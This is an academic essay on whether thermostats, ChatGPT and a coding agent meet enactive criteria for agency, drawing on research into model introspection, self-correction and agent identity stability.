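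The observer has a larger role in a case that includes a person. At an Antarctic station in winter, the heating keeps the engineer alive and the engineer keeps it running, so if either stops, the other soon will. By the 2009 criterion, the two together seem to form an individual, but so does the engineer alone. This isn't a contradiction, because Barandiaran and colleagues allowed autonomous systems to overlap. But anyone asking whether "the system" is an agent has to say which of the two they mean. Abel and colleagues are right that the observer has to make this choice, but making it doesn't create either network.

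In *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, Rider answers a similar objection to a closely related theory of living organization, developed by Moreno and others. Critics complain that the theory applies to too many simple, non-living things. Rider replies that it was never meant as a strict definition. It is better understood as a very general model, which gives up precision to cover many cases, and biologists should judge it by how well it guides experiments. This reply deals with the flame, because a useful model can have awkward instances. But such a model can't by itself establish that thermostats are really not agents, which the three conditions were supposed to do.

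### The case for the observer

The best support for the observer-relative view comes from Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we predict that a thermostat's metal strip will bend as it cools and close a contact. From the design stance, we ignore the metal and assume that the thermostat will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat the thermostat as wanting the room at 20°C and believing that the room is colder. On this view, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is a good way to understand it. The intentional stance adds little for a thermostat, because the design stance is just as easy to use, but it is almost indispensable for a chess opponent, whether a person or a program.

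Observers choose the stance, but they can't call just anything an agent, because the stance's predictions can turn out to be wrong. For example, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own goals.

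When countries took the median vote, treating them as agents reduced the prediction error by 88.6%, compared with assuming that pollution would stay the same. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, a more elaborate system designed to make honest voting worthwhile, the reduction was 95%. When each country let one randomly chosen citizen decide, treating countries as agents made the predictions 9.3% worse. So whether treating a country as an agent improves predictions depends on how the country votes, which the observer doesn't control.

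Prediction also has a practical advantage, because people can test it without first agreeing on what a self-maintaining network is. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026), Simon McGregor made a similar case in 2016. He complained that the three conditions were hard to express mathematically and proposed instead to interpret systems as if they were agents.

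Enactivists reply that the two sides are answering different questions. The voting rule changes how predictable a country is, but in the simulation it doesn't change whether the country maintains itself. A bacterium whose path nobody can predict still has to find sugar or die. Ohmura and colleagues likewise object that predicting behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism that causes it. The reply is fair if we want to know what kind of thing a system is, though the intentional stance may be all we need to predict what it will do next.

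Researchers who study goals in AI systems have a similar disagreement. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models ranked in roughly the same order on four composite tasks, which suggests that the tests detect something stable in the models. But a model can pursue a task persistently without the goal being its own in the enactive sense, so the ranking isn't evidence for or against normativity.

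### What a formal frame would need

In physics, "frame-dependent" has an exact meaning. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, and a formula converts between the two. The theory also lets us work out what is the same in every frame, such as whether two trains collide. Abel and colleagues list the four parts of a frame but give no rule for converting between frames, so we can't work out which facts about agency would hold in all of them. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition and a formal proof for later.

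Jørgensen and colleagues cite Abel and colleagues without setting out to answer them, but they supply part of what is missing. They relate a detailed causal model to a coarser one. One set of maps translates the values of the variables, and another translates experimental changes. The coarser model is valid if making a change in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the change first and then making it in the coarser model.

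They then prove that switching to a coarser description can't by itself make agency appear if two conditions hold. The detailed parts must follow rules that don't respond to changes elsewhere, and the coarser description must preserve every difference in the inputs.

The thermostat shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose an observer records only whether the room is "cold", meaning below 22°C, or "warm". The heating comes on only below 20°C. In a well-insulated house, perhaps 30% of the cold hours are below 20°C, so the heating is on for 30% of them. In a draughty house, the figure might be 80%. To this observer, the thermostat seems to change its policy to suit the building, although its rule is the same in both. The apparent agency comes from grouping 19°C with 21°C, and a more detailed record would remove it. This example covers only one of the four choices, that of causal variables,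 but it gives researchers a way to test the general worry about frames.

Other formal work starts from the organism. *A Matter of Time* gives operational definitions under which a system is autonomous only if whatever makes its components is itself made within the system. A thermostat fails this condition. The definitions are partly meant to answer critics who say that biological agency is an empty label for ordinary mechanisms. Another approach measures how much a system's information about its surroundings contributes to its survival. To use it, researchers must already know what the agent is, which Baltieri lists as a limitation in lecture slides. Ohmura and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Baltieri and Suzuki, which examined three mathematical approaches and found that none met all the requirements for agency.

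Ohmura and colleagues try to explain how a system could start an action itself. They assume two levels. The lower one contains physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections in a neural network, and the upper one contains the functions that those quantities determine. If that were all, the upper level would be redundant, because we could replace any statement about the functions with one about the physical quantities, and the system would obey lower-level laws alone.

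They therefore add a sequence of symbols that combines the functions into equations, and a separate law that changes the sequence over time. A feedback mechanism adjusts the physical quantities until the current equation holds. The scheme has two laws:

1. next physical state = p(current physical state, error in the current equation)
2. next sequence of symbols = P(current sequence, other influences)

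For example, let the function X add 2 to a number and the function Y multiply it by 3, and suppose the sequence requires that their order make no difference. Starting from 5, multiplying first gives 17 and adding first gives 21, so the error is 4. The feedback mechanism can remove this error by reducing the multiplier from 3 to 1. Now the second law changes the sequence, which instead requires that adding twice give the same result as multiplying. From 5, adding twice gives 9 and multiplying gives 5. This puts the system out of balance without requiring any outside change, and it has to raise the multiplier to 1.8.

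Ohmura and colleagues identify the second law with the "I" that starts an action. They argue that this satisfies individuality, because the "I" is inside the system, and asymmetry, because the upper level sets the equations and the lower level only adjusts to them. They are more cautious about normativity. The mechanism can generate goals, but they say it isn't yet clear how a system would determine "meaningful" ones.

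The result depends on treating the sequence of symbols as independent of the lower level. Any real machine has to store those symbols in something physical. If a modeller includes the memory chip among the physical quantities, the second law becomes part of the first, and there is again only one level. Ohmura and colleagues regard differences in hardware as inessential to agency, but that judgement is another version of the choice between parameters and variables, and their equations don't remove that choice.

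They also set aside how a system determines its own boundary, which they treat as a separate question from how it starts an action. This omits the part of the 2009 account that best withstands the argument about frames. An engineer could put the arithmetic above on a chip inside a thermostat, and the chip would have an "I" by this definition, even though the engineer decided where the chip ended and wrote both of its laws.

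## ChatGPT, a language model that answers prompts

Fifteen years after the three conditions appeared, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied them to ChatGPT in *Transforming Agency*. They concluded that ChatGPT fails the individuality and normativity conditions completely and the interactional asymmetry condition partly, and that large language models are not agents.

Some people had called chatbots sentient or treated them as accountable authors, while others dismissed them as "stochastic parrots" that string words together by chance. Barandiaran and Almendros argued against both views. They thought test scores couldn't settle whether a language model is an agent, because a machine can perform a task without acting. So they looked at how these models work, with GPT-3 as their main example.

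GPT-3 cuts text into tokens, fragments of about four characters. It turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers and passes the lists through 96 layers of arithmetic. Each layer adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens before it. GPT-3 then assigns a probability to each of 50,257 possible next tokens.

### The argument under each condition

Barandiaran and Almendros found it hard to say what "the system" is in ChatGPT's case. It could be the text that the model is processing, but that begins as the user's words. It could be the network, but that is only a set of operations applied to whatever text arrives. Or it could be the hardware, but the chips work the same way whatever they are calculating, and they persist when they are idle. This uncertainty alone wouldn't show that ChatGPT isn't an individual, since people also disagree about where some organisms end. The stronger objection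 is that none of the candidates keeps itself going. Engineers and power stations do that, as they do for the thermostat.

One of the three reasons given for why ChatGPT fails the normativity condition is that nothing is at risk for it. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food starves, but ChatGPT is in the same state after a bad answer as after a good one.

ChatGPT's goals come from outside, because engineers choose the loss function used to train it. This formula measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. Given "Elephants don't play", an untrained model might put "purple" first and "chess" far down the list. An algorithm then changes every weight slightly to make "chess" more likely, and repeats this over a vast amount of text.

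The last reason is a symptom that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, namely that language models never realize they have made a mistake unless prompted. The models can often find the errors in an answer, however, if someone asks them to look.

They granted that ChatGPT's output is "purpose-structured". People wrote the training text for their own purposes, and the model reproduces the structure those purposes gave the text. Its cake recipe puts the steps in a sensible order, although nothing in the model is trying to make a cake.

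Interactional asymmetry is the hardest of the three conditions to judge. A prompt starts the process, which then runs passively to the next output. But every token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so the model changes the conditions that determine its later output. Barandiaran and Almendros thought that this feedback moves a model some way towards being the source of what it does, especially when engineers add memory and tools.

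Needing a prompt shouldn't count heavily against ChatGPT, because a gliding bird doesn't start the wind either. The 2009 account requires only that an agent modulate its coupling with its environment, and ChatGPT arguably does. It ends its turn by producing a special stop token, much as a mussel shuts its shell, and when it asks the user a question, it affects what the user sends next. The case for calling ChatGPT reactive therefore depends more on the other reason given, that it has no internal state.

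### Whether a language model has an internal state

In the equation for modulation, the change in the coupling has to come from the state of the system, so if ChatGPT has no state, it can't modulate its coupling. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that it stores nothing at any step, and that the only trace of its processing is the text it has produced. They compared it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

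The software that runs these models doesn't recompute the whole text for every new token, so descriptions that say it does are wrong if taken literally. To avoid that waste, it stores some of the numbers it has calculated for each token and reuses them when processing later ones. With GPT-3's dimensions, this cache holds about 2.4 million numbers per token. Barandiaran and Almendros mention in a footnote that the model doesn't reprocess the whole input, but only as a point about computational efficiency.

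A defender can reply that the cache is only a convenience, because the text and the weights determine its contents. An engineer could delete it, rebuild it from the text and get the same answers.

But an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) shows that these stored numbers can affect a model's answers independently of the text. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into an answer by the company's model Claude Opus 4.1, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding a pattern associated with bread to the model's internal activity before the word appeared. This time the model said it had meant the word and gave a reason for it. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from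 the earlier internal activity.

In a related test, the best models noticed a planted concept only about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that there is no internal state at all.

Barandiaran and Almendros also suggest that readers test a chatbot by asking it to think of a number and keep it secret. Suppose it agrees, and you ask whether the number is above five. If you rerun the conversation from that point several times and get "yes" on some runs and "no" on others, the model hadn't settled on a number. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this kind of ability systematically and found that models fail to hold and update a value that never appears in the text. So language models have internal states that affect what they do later, but they are poor at using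 them to keep track of information they haven't written down.

The claim also depends on the model's design. The model in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) has an internal state, because it reasons by passing hidden states from one step to the next without writing anything down. On 32% of questions, it settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another, which became its final answer. In 72% of these reversals, the dropped answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. Accuracy was 34% higher on questions with a reversal.

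The argument itself also has a problem, because ChatGPT looks less passive than Barandiaran and Almendros suggested whether the growing text is part of the system or part of its environment. They said that it is unclear where the system ends. If the text belongs to the system, ChatGPT has a large state that it changes with every token. If the text belongs to the environment, ChatGPT is constantly changing the environment that governs its next step.

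### Noticing mistakes without being asked

The claim that a model never notices its own mistakes was roughly true of the chatbots of 2023. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the problem by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition the user's message contained the error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error appeared at the start of the model's own answer, and the model continued from there. The "blind spot" compares the two:

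blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers 80% of the time from a user's error but only 20% of the time from its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. These models could correct the error when it came from a user, but usually didn't when it was in their own answer.

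Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before answering, had a small blind spot or even a negative one. Tsui also found that adding the single word "Wait" after the error had nearly the same effect as this training:

| Model family | Accuracy of the standard version | Standard version with "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
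| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |

These were mostly planted errors, and a model's own errors may be harder for it to detect. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, studied models' own errors on mathematics problems. Standard models corrected themselves in fewer than 1% of 4,800 attempts, nearly always after running into an obvious contradiction. Each of the four reasoning models did so hundreds of times. In between 22% and 35% of those corrections, the model re-examined an earlier step without any visible sign of trouble. No user had asked for a check, so "never" is false of reasoning models.

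They are not very good at it, though. On average, only about 24% of these spontaneous doubts arose when the reasoning had gone wrong. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million pieces of reasoning and found that the models changed approach in about 6% of them, which seldom improved the answer. The models they tested were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest current ones.

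Models also correct some errors without mentioning them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models continued from reasoning that contained a planted error. They openly corrected it in 26.9% of cases, carried it through to a wrong answer in 27.8%, and reached the right answer without mentioning it in the other 45.3%. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the DeepSeek-R1 models recovered without mentioning the error in 55% to 78% of cases on one set of problems, and openly corrected it in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases on those problems and 81.9% on a second set. How often a model openly corrects an error therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

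*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the most interesting result for normativity. Yuan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, the classifier ranked the correct one higher about 95% of the time. Yet when the models rated their own confidence out of five, they averaged 4.55 for incorrect reasoning and 4.87 for correct reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also tried four ways of using the internal signal to fix the errors, and all four failed, so the signal tracks whether the reasoning is going well but doesn't regulate it.

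Doubt seems to have more effect once it is in the text. When Kim and colleagues cut off failed attempts partway and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", about 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) similarly reports that expressions of doubt supplied from outside steered four open models away from wrong paths, but that the models were bad at detecting their own errors as they went along.

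### How much of the verdict survives

The argument about individuality doesn't depend on either of these two claims, so its conclusion is unaffected. A model that had a rich internal state and caught all its mistakes would still do nothing to keep its weights, its text or its chips in existence.

Reasoning models still fail the normativity condition, even though they can correct their own mistakes. Barandiaran and Egbert distinguish following a norm from establishing one. A model that goes back to fix a slip in its arithmetic, without being told to at that moment, is following the norm that the answer should be correct. But nothing about the model's own continuation makes a wrong answer bad for it. Self-correction is evidence that a system is sensitive to a standard, but little evidence of whose standard it is.

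The verdict on asymmetry should change. Without the claim that ChatGPT has no state, the remaining objections are that it waits for a prompt and that it has no norms of its own to guide the interaction. The first is weak, for the reason given above. The second is serious, but it belongs to the normativity condition, and counting it under asymmetry as well makes the case against ChatGPT look broader than it is. A current reasoning model largely meets the asymmetry condition if that condition requires only modulating its coupling with the environment. It fails if the modulation must also serve the system's own norms, but that is a failure of normativity.

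### Whether norms from training can become the model's own

Everyone gets some of their norms from other people. A violinist learns from a teacher what counts as playing in tune, but after some years a wrong note is a failure by her own standard. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that an agent able to create its own norms can also make external norms its own. So the fact that developers chose the loss function can't by itself show that a trained model has no norms.

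Evolution supports the same point more strongly. Bacteria did not choose to seek sugar. Natural selection shaped their sensors and flagella over billions of years by discarding the variants that did worse, much as training discards weights that predict badly. If a system shaped from outside cannot have its own norms, then bacteria have none either, and the account loses its clearest example of an agent.

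In their enactive reply to Millikan, Barandiaran and Egbert argued that a cell's norms come from its present organization, not its history. A bacterium that came together by chance, with no ancestors, would still need sugar and would die without it. If ChatGPT's weights came together by chance on a disk, they would produce the same answers as ChatGPT, but a false answer would be no worse for them than a true one.

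The reply seems right, but it has a consequence that enactivists don't always accept. If history doesn't matter for the bacterium, it shouldn't matter for ChatGPT either, so the argument can't rely on the external loss function, which isn't even running when someone uses the model. The verdict on normativity then rests only on the claim that nothing is at stake for the model.

It can probably do so for a chatbot. The violinist's standard is hers because it belongs to a network of habits that her playing maintains and that fades if she stops. A model's trained dispositions don't depend on its behaviour in this way. In ordinary use the weights are fixed, so a disposition to honesty doesn't get stronger or weaker however many honest or dishonest answers the model gives.

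Patterns within a single conversation are a slightly better candidate, because what a model has written makes similar text more likely. Tsui cites evidence that after a model states something false, it often goes on to say things that fit the falsehood. But the earlier text remains even if the model does nothing to maintain it, so the pattern isn't precarious.

Training looks more like forming a habit. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and the ones that score well become more likely. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written set of principles, and learns from the revisions. Here the model's own activity changes its dispositions. But people wrote the principles and decided to run the training, whereas the kind of habit Egbert and Barandiaran simulated doesn't need anyone to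 grade it.

The dispositions are also easy to change from outside. Kim and colleagues report that as few as 800 training examples can instil or suppress the habit of voicing doubt. Tsui reduced one model's blind spot by 76% with 5,306 examples. Human habits can change too, so this isn't decisive, but nothing in these experiments suggests that a model did anything to preserve its disposition.

### Rival accounts of the same machine

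Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that ChatGPT does well on other theories of agency. Functionalists define mental capacities by what they do, so a system that draws the right inferences from information about the world can count as an agent, whatever it is made of. For example, a person who reads a forecast of rain infers that they should take an umbrella. A language model can make the same inference and tell you to take one, without seeing the rain, just as a person can when reading the forecast indoors.

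The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls such systems "agency without intelligence". As Barandiaran and Almendros summarize the view, an agent needs only the ability to perform certain actions and enough independence to do so without outside control. They object that this makes any output an action and ignores the difference between reaching for a bicycle and being blown towards it by the wind. They would instead call language models a collective intelligence without agency, because the models draw on what millions of people have written but have no purposes of their own.

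Some of this dispute is about what "agent" means. Floridi's definition is close to the one used in 1990s computer science, and nobody denies that ChatGPT is an agent in that sense. The substantive disagreement is about responsibility. Barandiaran and Almendros fear that calling ChatGPT an agent obscures the responsibility of the people who build and use it.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also reject the idea that language models are already agents, but for a different reason. Their definition of agency doesn't require life or consciousness, but it does require that what an agent does always depend on three things: its environment, its repertoire of possible behaviour, and its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. For example, a cat that has learned it enjoys pushing mugs off tables meets the definition.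 They think current language models don't meet it, but might if given the right memory and tools.

Their definition gives nearly the opposite ranking from the three conditions. They say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but don't act authentically, because a cell's responses depend on what kind of organism it is and not on what it has learned. A bacterium therefore doesn't count as an agent, but a language model with a suitable memory might. People who find it obvious that a bacterium acts will reject this definition, but those who think agency is about having a say in what one does may prefer it, and the three conditions give them no reason to change their minds.

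In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) takes the more severe view that the norms in a conversation with a chatbot all lie on the human side. People decide whether an answer is correct and are accountable for using it, and the answer has no standing until someone takes it up. Fenoglio holds that this is true however capable the model becomes. Like the critics who denied that a bacterium follows norms, Fenoglio ties norms to a social practice, and no test of a model's behaviour can show that it has a position in one. Evidence such as Lindsey's therefore can't count against this view as it did against the claim about unnoticed mistakes, but the failures of current models don't support it either. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position in a social practice.

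Other critics share the enactive starting point. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argue that language models lack the embodiment, participation and precariousness of human language, and that current designs probably can't supply them. The biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks algorithms only mimic agency, because a living thing makes itself and can therefore set its own goals, while a program receives its goals from someone else. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke asked in 2009 what an AI system would need in order to meet enactive standards. Barandiaran and Almendros, who are more open than Jaeger to the idea of digital agency, think that some properties of agency arise from the materials of living bodies but see no reason to rule out new forms of agency in digital systems.

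### Interlocutors and "midtended" agency

Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an interlocutor automaton rather than an agent. An automaton carries out complicated operations without supervision but doesn't define its own identity or norms. They reserve "action" for what agents do and use "task" for something that either a person or a machine can carry out. For example, translating a letter is a task that counts as an action when a translator does it and as an operation when ChatGPT does.

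ChatGPT is an "interlocutor" in two senses. It takes part in conversations, and it also stands between its users and the huge body of writing it learned from, like a library that talks. People can hold an imaginary conversation with an absent friend by making up the friend's replies. ChatGPT does produce replies, but Barandiaran and Almendros think that the user still imagines that there is someone replying.

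They are most original on what happens when a writer and a language model work closely together. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s that a notebook can be part of a person's thinking, an idea they call the extended mind. But a notebook is passive. Someone writing alone is carried along by the sentence, and sometimes stops, thinks "that isn't what I meant" and changes it. Both the momentum and the checking come from the writer. When a language model suggests the rest of each sentence, drawing on the writer's earlier documents, some of the momentum comes from the model. The writer may accept a phrase as exactly what they meant, although they hadn't yet thought of it.

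Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly in the writer and partly between the writer and the model. The model contributes to the writer's intention but has none of its own, and the writer is still the only agent.

Tomczyk goes further and argues that the person and the device can together be an agent. If each continually affects what the other does next, they form a new system, which works towards something that neither could achieve alone. Only the human part supplies the boundary, the initiative and the values, but she still counts the whole as an agent because the processes that carry out the work run through all of it. She draws on Fred Cummins, who reconsidered the example of the kitten that its mother pulls close. If we treat the cat family as one system, the movement comes from inside it, and Cummins concludes that the family meets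 all three conditions.

Grouping things together doesn't make them depend on one another. A newborn kitten would die without its mother, but the mother would survive without the kitten, so the two don't form the closed network that the individuality condition requires. A writer and ChatGPT are even further from forming one, because the writer would survive if the service went down and the model would be unaffected if the writer gave up. If only the human part sets the boundary, that is a good reason to say that a person is acting with a machine's help, but a poor reason to count the two together as a second agent.

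Her case is stronger at the level of habits. Somebody who has written with a language model every day for years may have skills that depend on it and would fade without it. Those skills could form part of a self-maintaining network, which would then extend beyond the writer's body. But a violinist's skills depend on a violin in the same way, and nobody concludes that the violin is an agent.

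## A coding agent: a language model with memory, tools and a loop

A bare language model can explain how to repair a program, but it can't open the file. Since 2023 engineers have been adding capabilities to these models, which Barandiaran and Almendros sort into five kinds: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and exchanges with other models. They thought these additions strengthen interactional asymmetry but contribute nothing to individuality or normativity. A coding agent, which is a language-model agent that writes and repairs software, usually has all five, so it is a good test of their claim.

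### One repair, step by step

Suppose a developer at an online bookshop asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests and look after the change until colleagues approve it. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program works as intended. The steps in this example follow the pattern in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent.

1. The agent runs the tests, and 2 out of 40 fail.
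2. It reads the error messages. The shop is charging postage on an order of exactly £50, which should go free.
3. It searches for the file that calculates postage and reads it.
4. It changes "more than 50" to "50 or more" and runs the tests again. One still fails.
5. It finds two calculations in the wrong order, swaps them and runs the tests again. All 40 pass.
6. It saves a note for later sessions, saying that the tests need the database to be running.
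7. It submits the change for review and schedules a check for comments in 10 minutes.

All this is driven by a short program, the usual loop of a language-model agent. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), a study built around a research prototype, prints the whole loop in a single listing. SuperCoder, the agent in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), stops when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when the agent reaches a limit on turns or time.

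The record of commands and results keeps growing, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When space runs short, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit early instructions. A new session starts without the old conversation, but the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's saved notes, whichever is less. The bookshop's note about the database will therefore reach an agent that has no other record of the repair.

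The last step uses a feature that Anthropic's *Scheduled tasks* describes. If the user doesn't specify an interval, the agent picks one between a minute and an hour after each run, depending on what it has just found. It can also stop the runs once the work is complete.

### Four candidates for the individual

In the sentence "the agent fixed the postage", "the agent" could refer to several things. One is the weights, but the same weights may be serving thousands of other people at that moment, and the repair doesn't change them. Another is the running session, which has its own beginning and history. But a user can fork a session, copying its history into a second one, and then both sessions have an equal claim to be the agent that fixed the postage.

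The model together with its scaffold is a more natural candidate, since neither could do the job alone, but its parts aren't fixed. The developer can switch models halfway through the session. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a scaffold update can change the agent's tools, how it manages its context and when it stops, even though the model stays the same.

The last candidate is the persona, the character that the agent presents to its users. In the scaffold described in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the persona is text that the software inserts at the start, as one module of the standing instructions alongside memory, rules and advice on tools.

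Having several candidates doesn't by itself count against individuality, since autonomous systems can overlap. On the 2009 account, we can choose among them by looking for processes that depend on one another and would each run down without the others. The table shows what produces each component of the bookshop's agent and what happens to that component if everyone leaves it alone.

| Component | What produces it | What happens if left alone |
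|---|---|---|
| Weights | A developer's training run | They stay as they are |
| Loop program | Engineers, often with AI help | It stays as it is |
| Persona | Whoever writes the instructions | It stays as it is |
| Saved notes | The agent | They stay as they are |
| Running session | The model and the loop program | It stops, but its record stays on disk |
| Next scheduled run | The previous run | It happens once, then lapses |

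Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure of stopping one process at a time leads to the same conclusion. Deleting the weights stops the session, but stopping the session doesn't affect the weights, the program or the notes. The session therefore depends on the other components, but they don't depend on it. The agent wrote the note about the database, but a file on a disk doesn't run down when the agent stops, so the note would be just as readable in five years if the agent never ran again. Disks do fail eventually, but the people who run the computers make copies.

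A system can have durable parts and still meet the individuality condition. A snail makes its shell, which can outlast it by centuries, but much of the rest of the snail rots within days of its death. While the snail is alive, the processes in those perishable parts keep one another going. The coding agent would need a similar network of processes among its parts, however many files it also had.

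Barandiaran and colleagues wrote that a frozen snapshot of an autonomous system is only "a picture of a dead organization". A coding agent, however, can resume from a snapshot. Claude Code saves each message and result to a file as it works, so a user can reopen the session later and carry on. Bacteria complicate this contrast, because biologists routinely freeze and revive them. But freezing works by stopping a bacterium's decay along with everything else. At room temperature, a bacterium that stops working is soon beyond repair, whereas the session file needs only a working disk.

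### The scheduled run as a self-renewing process

In one row of the table, unlike the others, the agent checks for comments and also sets the time of its next check, which starts the next run. If a run ends without scheduling another, Anthropic's software allows one fallback run about 20 minutes later. If that run doesn't schedule one either, the series ends. Runs and wake-ups therefore depend on each other, and the series ends unless its own activity renews it. On paper, this is a closed and precarious network, and it comes close to passing the test that the simulated habit suggested.

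The series of wake-ups has only a very weak claim to individuality. It expires after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run. If the process running it has crashed when a wake-up comes due, the series stops until the user asks for it to continue. Neither limit rules out individuality, because bacteria also have limited powers of repair. A defender could also compare the series' dependence on the weights and the computer to a plant's dependence on sunlight.

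However, the agent doesn't regulate anything for the sake of the series. It chooses the interval to suit the review, and it should end the series when the reviewers approve the change. If the series continued after the approval, it would be malfunctioning by everyone's standard, and it has no standard of its own that could conflict with theirs. Similarly, a man with a job to get to may reset his alarm every night after it has woken him that morning, but nobody would call his alarm-setting an individual.

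Even if we counted the series as an individual, it would be the wrong one. When people say that the same agent is back at work the next day, they usually mean the weights, the notes and the persona, which all survive the end of the series.

### Measuring whether it stays the same agent

Engineers care whether an agent's identity is stable, because an agent that changes character halfway through a job is hard to rely on. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, proposed ways to measure this stability. They define identity as the set of attributes that stay within a chosen distance of their earlier values over a chosen period. An attribute can therefore belong to an agent's identity over an hour but not over a month.

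In one group of experiments, they gave a model a description of the agent it was to be, had it converse with a second model, and compared its later descriptions of itself with the original. The similarity fell as the conversation went on. Perrier and Bennett attribute such drift to features of the underlying model, such as its sensitivity to small changes in wording. They also note that everything reaches the model as language, which makes it hard to separate the description of an agent from its surroundings. In the bookshop, the persona and the error messages arrive in the same stream of text.

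Two of their measures show what kind of stability is in question. The first covers recovery after something has pushed the agent off course:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original after correction ÷ distance before correction)

If a misleading prompt moves the agent's self-description 0.4 away from the original, and a corrective prompt reduces that distance to 0.1, the recovery is 75%. But the experimenter supplies the corrective prompt, and a cell that recovered only when a biologist repaired it wouldn't be maintaining itself. A test closer to the individuality condition would leave out the correction and measure whether the self-description returned toward the original through the agent's own activity.

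The second measure, persistence, compares the agent's account of itself and its goals across sessions:

persistence = average of (1 − distance between successive sessions ÷ largest distance between any two sessions)

Suppose the account moves by 0.01 between the first and second sessions and by another 0.01 between the second and third, so that the first and third are 0.02 apart. The score is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if every distance were ten times larger. With only two sessions, any change brings the score close to zero. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which hardly affects these figures.) So the score depends more on the shape of the drift than on its size, and a low score doesn't show that an agent has changed much.

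Even a better formula would not make this a test of individuality. The easiest way to make an agent describe itself the same way each session is to store the description in a file and load it at the start, which would raise the score by adding the one kind of component that lasts without the agent's help. Sameness is also a poor guide to individuality, since a stone would score well on any measure of it, while a bacterium constantly replaces its own molecules. Drift in a coding agent is a problem for its users, but it isn't why the agent fails the individuality condition, and fixing it wouldn't help the agent meet that condition.

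### Schedules, notes and permissions in the coupling equations

The bookshop's agent does much better on interactional asymmetry. In the equations for coupling and modulation, S is the session (the text so far and the numbers the model has calculated from it), and E is the shop's code, the computer and the reviewers. Each command changes E and each result changes S, so the first two equations apply easily. Q is the set of conditions that govern this exchange, and p is the part of Q that the agent can alter.

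| Condition | Who sets it | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the next check | The agent | Yes, from one minute to one hour ahead |
| Notes that later sessions load | The agent | Yes |
| Available tools | Designers and the user | Partly, by writing scripts and then running them |
| Permission to act without asking | The user | Not by design |
| Hard blocks on certain actions | The user | Not by design |

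The schedule gives the clearest case of the third equation, Δp = H(S). In the afternoon, the reviewers are commenting and the agent checks every 10 minutes. By evening nobody has commented for a while, so the agent lengthens the interval to an hour. Although the reviewers have done nothing except stop commenting, a comment that would have reached the agent within 10 minutes may now take up to an hour. Here Δp is 50 minutes, and H is whatever in the model turns a record with no recent comments into a longer interval.

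The hard blocks belong to Q but not to p. Anthropic distinguishes written instructions, which the model reads but may not follow, from hooks, which are small programs that can stop an action whatever the model outputs. A hook limits the agent much as gravity limits the diver, who can choose when to jump but not how fast to fall.

Software makes the old difficulty about parameters and variables more pressing. The agent writes to a file both when it corrects the postage rule and when it saves its note about the database. The first looks like a change to the environment and the second like a change in the terms of the coupling, but a modeller could put both files in E. The files still differ, because the scaffold loads the notes into every later session, where they affect how the agent deals with everything it meets, while the postage file affects the agent only if the agent opens it. Anyone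 can check this by reading the scaffold's code.

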